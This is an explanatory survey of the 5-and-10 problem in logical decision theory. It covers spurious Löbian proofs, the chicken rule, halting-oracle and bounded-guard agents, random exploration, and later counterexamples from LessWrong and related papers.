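Demski and Garrabrant gave a simpler example in which the agent needs neither Q nor an oracle. It spends a limited time looking for a proof that taking the $5 yields some x, taking the $10 yields some y, and x is greater than y. If it finds one, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

With enough time, the agent finds a proof of "A()=1 ⇒ U()=5, and A()=2 ⇒ U()=0" and takes the $5 instead of the $10. If the agent finds such a proof, it takes the $5, which makes the first half of the statement true and the second half vacuously true. The statement is therefore provable by Löb's theorem.

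*Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* (2019) reduces the agent's rule to "if I can prove that I will take the $5, I take the $5". The two rules are equivalent in this world because U() never returns 0 when the agent takes the $10, so the spurious statement is true exactly when the agent takes the $5. The flaw is easier to see in the reduced rule, where the agent wrongly treats a proof that it will take the $5 as a reason to take it.

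The phrase "with enough time" needs some support, because Löb's theorem guarantees that a proof exists but doesn't limit its length. Andrew Critch published a bounded form of the theorem in 2019 that provides this support, and *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) restates it. Suppose a statement includes a length limit k, and the system can prove for all large k that the statement is true if it has a proof no longer than k. Then, for large enough k, the statement has a proof no longer than k. A generous length limit therefore doesn't protect this agent from the spurious proof.

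In the comments under *Decision Theory* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2018), an earlier online version of the argument, Eigil Rischel asked why the same reasoning doesn't also prove that the $10 is better. It doesn't because the agent takes the $5 if it finds a proof in favour of the $5, and takes the $10 only if it finds no such proof. Even if the system proves that the $10 is better, it can't prove that there is no proof in favour of the $5, because that would require it to prove its own consistency.

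Demski and Garrabrant conceded that they had "slightly cheated" by building in this asymmetry. They also considered an agent that searches for proofs comparing the two actions, shortest first, and takes whichever action the first proof it finds favours. In the world of the two bills it takes the $10, because the natural proofs are very short. But in a world that is harder to predict, the shortest proof may be spurious, for the same reason as in Slepnev's example with the long calculation.

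### For which searches does the argument work?

A later LessWrong post, *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*, challenged the step from "this statement is provable" to "I take the $5". An agent that stops at the first proof favouring either action might find a proof for the $10 first. The agent would have to prove that this doesn't happen, and it cannot do so by assuming that its system is consistent. The post accepted that the step is valid for an agent that looks for a proof of one particular statement, but called such an agent too contrived to be interesting because it could never take the $10.

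The objection is right about some searches, but the step is valid for more of them than the post allowed. What matters is whether the agent can prove that a spurious proof, if there is one, would determine its choice:

| How the agent searches | Does a spurious proof guarantee that it takes the $5? |
|---|---|
| It looks only for a proof of X, as Q does | Yes, because no other proof can stop the search |
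| It looks for any proof that favours the $5, and takes the $10 by default (Demski and Garrabrant) | Yes, because every proof that stops the search leads to the $5 |
| It tests utilities in a known order, with 5 first for the $5 and 0 first for the $10 (Benson-Tilsen) | Yes, because it would record 0 before reaching 10 |
| It stops at the first proof that favours either bill | Not in general, because a proof that favours the $10 may come first |
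| It collects all proofs up to a generous limit and picks the highest utility, as in Slepnev's 2010 algorithm | No, because it also finds the natural proof that the $10 yields 10 |

The code of the agent in the second row allows it to take the $10, and the agent does not look for one fixed statement. Its design is still biased towards the $5, as suspected in the post. Demski replied to a similar question that every search must follow some order, and that people who build theorem provers rarely consider that the order could affect which theorems are true. They could therefore introduce such a bias without noticing.

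In a reply to the post, Nesov said that the five-and-ten problem does not depend on any particular algorithm. An agent that is going to take the $10 may still consider a world in which it takes the $5, and we can ask what reasoning would have led it to choose so badly there. Nesov regarded this as a test for decision algorithms, which they need not fail. Often you can't run the test without first changing the algorithm, in which case you are deliberately breaking it to learn from how it fails.

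## How did the same researchers try to block spurious proofs?

The main fix, the chicken rule, predates Slepnev's March 2012 example of a spurious proof by almost a year. In a comment on the December 2011 post *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, Nesov dated his explicit statement of the rule to April 2011: "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". Members of the mailing list had been looking for conditions under which an agent is certain to find the intended moral argument, and the rule was one of them.

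An agent with the rule first checks whether its formal system proves that it will not take some action. If so, it takes that action at once. The rule is named after the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and each hopes that the other will swerve. The agent threatens to make one of the system's theorems false, but never has to carry out the threat if the system is sound.

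Although the rule never comes into play, it changes what the system can prove about the agent. The Löbian arguments for taking the $5 need a proof that if the system proves the agent won't take the $10, then the agent won't take it. For an agent that has the rule and checks the $10 first, the system instead proves that the agent will take the $10 if the system proves that it won't, so Löb's theorem no longer has the premise it needs.

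### The halting-oracle model

A few days before the December post, Slepnev had sent the list a thought experiment with a halting oracle, and Nesov noticed that the chicken rule gives a much cleaner result in that setting. The agent uses the oracle only to ask whether a formal system S, such as Peano arithmetic, proves a given statement. This is a question about halting, because a program that goes through all proofs until it finds one of the statement stops only if there is one. The agent then works in three steps:

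1. For each action a, it asks whether S proves that A() does not return a. If S does, the agent returns a.
2. For each action a, it finds a utility u such that S proves "A()=a ⇒ U()=u". If no such u exists for some action, the agent gives up.
3. It returns the action with the highest utility found in step 2.

Slepnev used two lemmas to show that this agent chooses well in Newcomb's problem, and they also apply to the choice between the two bills. According to the first lemma, S has natural proofs of "A()=1 ⇒ U()=5" and "A()=2 ⇒ U()=10".

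The other lemma is that S proves no other utility for either action. Suppose S also proved "A()=2 ⇒ U()=0". As with the 2010 agent, S could then prove that A() does not return 2, because it would have proved two different utilities for that action. The oracle would report this in step 1, and the agent would return 2, making S unsound. So if S is sound, the agent finds only 5 for action 1 and 10 for action 2, whatever order it tests the utilities in, and it takes the $10.

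Slepnev confirmed to a reader that S cannot prove the second lemma itself. Another reader asked which action the agent returns if S proves that it takes neither. The answer was that the agent returns whichever action it checks first, and that the order doesn't matter because S can prove this only if it is unsound.

Without the oracle, the agent would never finish step 1, because it would search forever for a refutation that does not exist. The oracle therefore replaces the length limit of the 2010 algorithm. It also prevents S from proving what the agent will decide, because the agent's run depends on the oracle answering "no", and S cannot prove that a statement has no proof. An inconsistent system proves everything, so S would have to prove its own consistency to prove that even one statement is unprovable.

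No real program has a halting oracle. If a program could predict whether any program halts, you could write another that runs the first on itself and does the opposite of what it predicts. Nesov (2012), in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*, called the chicken rule the diagonal step because it uses the same trick, with the agent's own formal system as the predictor.

### A guard of finite length

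Nesov's post, published about two weeks before Slepnev's example, also gives a version of the rule for ordinary programs. An agent that is an ordinary program cannot prevent its system from ever proving what the agent does, but it only has to avoid predicting its decision before making it.

Suppose the agent goes through proofs in order of length and stops once it has a utility for each action. If the natural proofs for both bills have length L or less, it decides by the time it has checked all proofs of length L. To protect this search, the agent first looks for proofs, up to a fixed length, that it won't take some action. If it finds one, it takes that action.

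How long must this guard be? Say that L is 1,000 symbols:

1. The natural proof of "A()=2 ⇒ U()=10" has at most 1,000 symbols.
2. Suppose there is also a spurious proof of "A()=2 ⇒ U()=0" with at most 1,000 symbols.
3. Put the two together and add a few lines, perhaps 50 symbols, noting that U() cannot return both 0 and 10. The result is a proof of at most 2,050 symbols that the agent does not take the $10.
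4. If the guard covers all proofs up to 2,050 symbols, the agent finds this refutation and takes the $10, so the system has proved something false.

A sound system therefore has no spurious proof of 1,000 symbols or fewer, and the agent finds the natural proofs before it could reach a longer spurious one. In general, the guard has to extend slightly beyond 2L. Once the agent has taken the $10, the system can trace the whole run to prove that the agent does not take the $5, but that proof is too long for the guard to find.

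Nesov noted that this gives the same guarantee as the oracle "at the cost of having to know L". That is a considerable drawback, because the agent was supposed to discover for itself how the world depends on its decision, and the programmer now has to know in advance how hard that discovery will be. The guard also takes a lot of computation, since doubling the length of the proofs roughly squares the number of candidates.

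A commenter called endoself also objected that the guard's length is part of the agent's code, so a longer guard could make proofs about the agent longer and thereby increase L. Nesov agreed that this was possible, though it does not happen in his example, because the natural proofs for the two bills ignore the agent's code. In the world with the cashier and the predictor, the proofs have to deal with that code. A proof that only mentions the guard's length grows by a few digits. But if a proof had to follow the guard's search and came out more than half as long as the guard, no guard would reach 2L. Nesov required L to remain an upper bound even after the programmer has used it to set the guard.

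In 2023 a LessWrong contributor who had independently arrived at the chicken rule proposed a version that does not need L. For each action, the agent searches longer and longer proofs for a utility and for a refutation of the action, and takes the action if it finds the refutation first. After finding a utility, it can also continue the search for refutations by, say, 100 symbols. This version blocks any spurious proof that works by first refuting the action, since the refutation is shorter than the proof built on it. But it doesn't block every spurious proof. If a spurious proof had 300 symbols and the natural proof had 1,000, combining them would give a refutation of over 1,300 symbols, and the agent would stop searching long before that.

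How soon an unguarded agent might find a Löbian proof depends on how short such proofs can be, which is still an open problem. *Math for AI safety* asks how many symbols are needed to prove a statement by Löb's theorem when the proof of the theorem's premise has a given length. Even a polynomial bound with explicit constants for one standard system would be new.

### A small chance of acting at random

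Several commenters suggested that the agent should occasionally act at random. Nobody could then prove that it won't take the $10, and it could compare the average payoffs given each action instead of looking for implications. This works in the plain two-bill world, where the averages are $5 and $10.

Slepnev replied that the mailing list had already discussed the idea, and that it fails when the world contains several copies of the agent, unless their random choices are correlated. He gave the reason more fully in the comments on *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*. Take the cashier who lays out the $10 only if the predictor returns 2, and suppose that the agent and the predictor each have a 2% chance of picking a number at random:

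- If the agent would otherwise take the $5, it reaches for the $10 only by accident. The predictor's accidents are independent, so it returns 2 only 1% of the time. Reaching for the $10 is worth 10 cents on average, and the agent prefers the $5.
- If the agent would otherwise take the $10, the predictor returns 2 in 99% of cases. Reaching for the $10 is worth $9.90, and the agent prefers it.

Either choice justifies itself, so the agent still has to deduce what its decision implies. If both programs used the same random draw, reaching for the $10 would be worth $10 in both cases. But specifying a shared draw amounts to telling the agent where its copies are, which it was supposed to work out for itself.

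One reader proposed leaving the agents unchanged and using the randomness only in the proofs, which would assume that each agent has a small, independent chance of being replaced by one that acts at random. Slepnev agreed that this would solve Newcomb's problem if all copies were replaced together, but thought that assumption was too strong and doubted that independent replacement would work.

Demski and Garrabrant added that uncertainty does not make an agent's expectations reasonable. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still find the spurious proof for that 95%. Uncertainty about its hardware can also mislead it. In their example, an agent always goes left because it expects that it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, in which case it would be insane and other things would go wrong too. This expectation is accurate but a bad reason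 to go left.

An agent could instead learn from experience by occasionally trying each action, which Demski and Garrabrant call epsilon-exploration. This works only if the agent can't predict when it is about to explore, so they suggest a rule much like the chicken rule, in which an agent that is too sure of its action takes a different one. But the agent still learns only what happens when it takes an action unexpectedly. For example, a security guard might get away with a single theft that nobody could have predicted, but an employer who can read the guard's source code would not hire one whose policy is to steal.

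### Substituting a different agent

*A possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals* avoids reasoning about the agent's own decision. The world program takes an agent as a parameter. To evaluate the $10, the agent constructs a modified copy of itself that returns 2 in this situation, and looks for a proof of what the world pays that copy. It does the same for the $5. Since each copy's choice is fixed, the proofs are very simple and don't involve Löb's theorem.

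A commenter agreed that this solves the five-and-ten problem but pointed out that it is essentially causal decision theory, which evaluates an action by changing the action alone and following its physical effects. It might therefore fail on the problems that proof-based agents were designed to solve. With the cashier, for example, substituting a new agent leaves the predictor's separate code untouched, so the agent may treat the prediction as fixed. Nesov removed the explicit parameter in 2010 to prevent this mistake. The post concedes a similar failure in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Its agent defects against a program that would have cooperated with an agent whose cooperation depended on the program's.

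### Where the chicken rule still fails

Benson-Tilsen found the chicken rule unsatisfying because the agent seems to sabotage its self-knowledge, and might delete the rule if it could edit its code. The rule also doesn't extend easily to an agent that reasons with probabilities, because taking any action that has probability zero may only give that action an infinitesimal probability.

*Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* describes an agent that pictures a number just before choosing it, and at no other time. If a brain scan shows that the agent will picture a 5, then supposing that it takes the $10 leads to a contradiction, even if you haven't first proved which bill it takes. This makes little difference for an agent with a provability oracle, because a contradiction derived from "A()=2" is one step away from a proof that A() does not return 2, and the oracle would detect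 that proof. It could matter for an agent with a limited search, which might act on the contradiction before finding the proof.

A more serious problem appeared in March 2013, when a LessWrong contributor showed that the order in which the agent checks its actions does matter. The contributor's example was a Prisoner's Dilemma between two agents that differ only in this order. The same thing can happen with the cashier, if the agent checks the $10 first and the predictor is a similar agent that checks the $5 first:

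1. Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so you can add the axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" without creating a contradiction.
2. Under this axiom, every statement is provable, including that the agent does not take the $10 and that the predictor does not return 1. Each program follows the chicken rule on the first action it checks, so the agent reaches for the $10 and the predictor returns 1.
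3. The cashier has not laid out the $10, so the agent gets nothing.
4. If Peano arithmetic proved that taking the $10 yields 10, this would contradict step 3. So it has no such proof.

The agent can prove at most that taking the $10 yields 0. It either takes the $5 or gives up. The extra axiom is false, but it describes a situation the system cannot rule out, and the agent's conclusions have to hold there too.

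A commenter proposed doing without the chicken rule. With a more powerful oracle, the agent could look through all provable statements of the form "if I take action a, I get at least u" and take the action with the highest u, or return an error if there was no highest. But this agent would return an error, again because of Löb's theorem. If the system proves that the agent returns an error, it also proves that the agent takes neither bill, so every u is provable, there is no highest, and the agent does return an error. By Löb's theorem, the system then proves that the agent returns an error.

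Another example comes from provability logic, which treats "it is provable that" as a logical operator. It concerns the agent that Soares and Fallenstein described, which tests outcomes from best to worst and has no separate chicken rule. The $5 pays 5 as usual. The $10 pays 10 unless Peano arithmetic proves that the agent does not take it, in which case it pays 0. An agent that takes the $10 really does get 10, since a sound system could not have proved that it wouldn't. But this agent takes the $5. Let C be the statement "if the agent takes the $10, it is provable that it doesn't":

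1. Suppose C is provable. By the rules of this world, it is then provable that taking the $10 yields 0.
2. Suppose also that the agent takes the $10. It can prove that the $5 yields 5, so its search ends by the time it has tested that outcome. It must therefore have found a proof that the $10 yields 10 or 5.
3. That conflicts with the 0 in step 1, so it is provable that the agent does not take the $10.
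4. So if C is provable, C is true. Peano arithmetic can carry out this reasoning, and by Löb's theorem it proves C.

The agent now has a proof that the $10 yields 0. A sound system can't also prove that it yields 10, so the agent takes the $5. As far as the agent can tell, it would take the $10 only if its system had proved that it wouldn't, and in that case the $10 is worthless. The argument applies to an agent that uses Peano arithmetic. For a stronger system, the world program would have to be changed to refer to that system's proofs.

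*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* uses a similar world to show that proof length does not identify the misleading implications either. In this world, the $10 pays 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't. The agent takes the $10 only if it finds a proof, up to some length n, that doing so yields 10. The proof that taking the $10 yields 0 is short, growing only with the logarithm of n. Any proof that it yields 10 must be longer than n, because the agent would have acted on a shorter one. The agent therefore takes the $5, and trusting the shorter proof would make that choice look correct.

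The short proof supposes that the agent takes the $10, from which it follows that the agent's search must have succeeded. This inference is logically valid, but it goes backwards from the decision to its cause, and Yudkowsky's diagrams block inferences of that kind.
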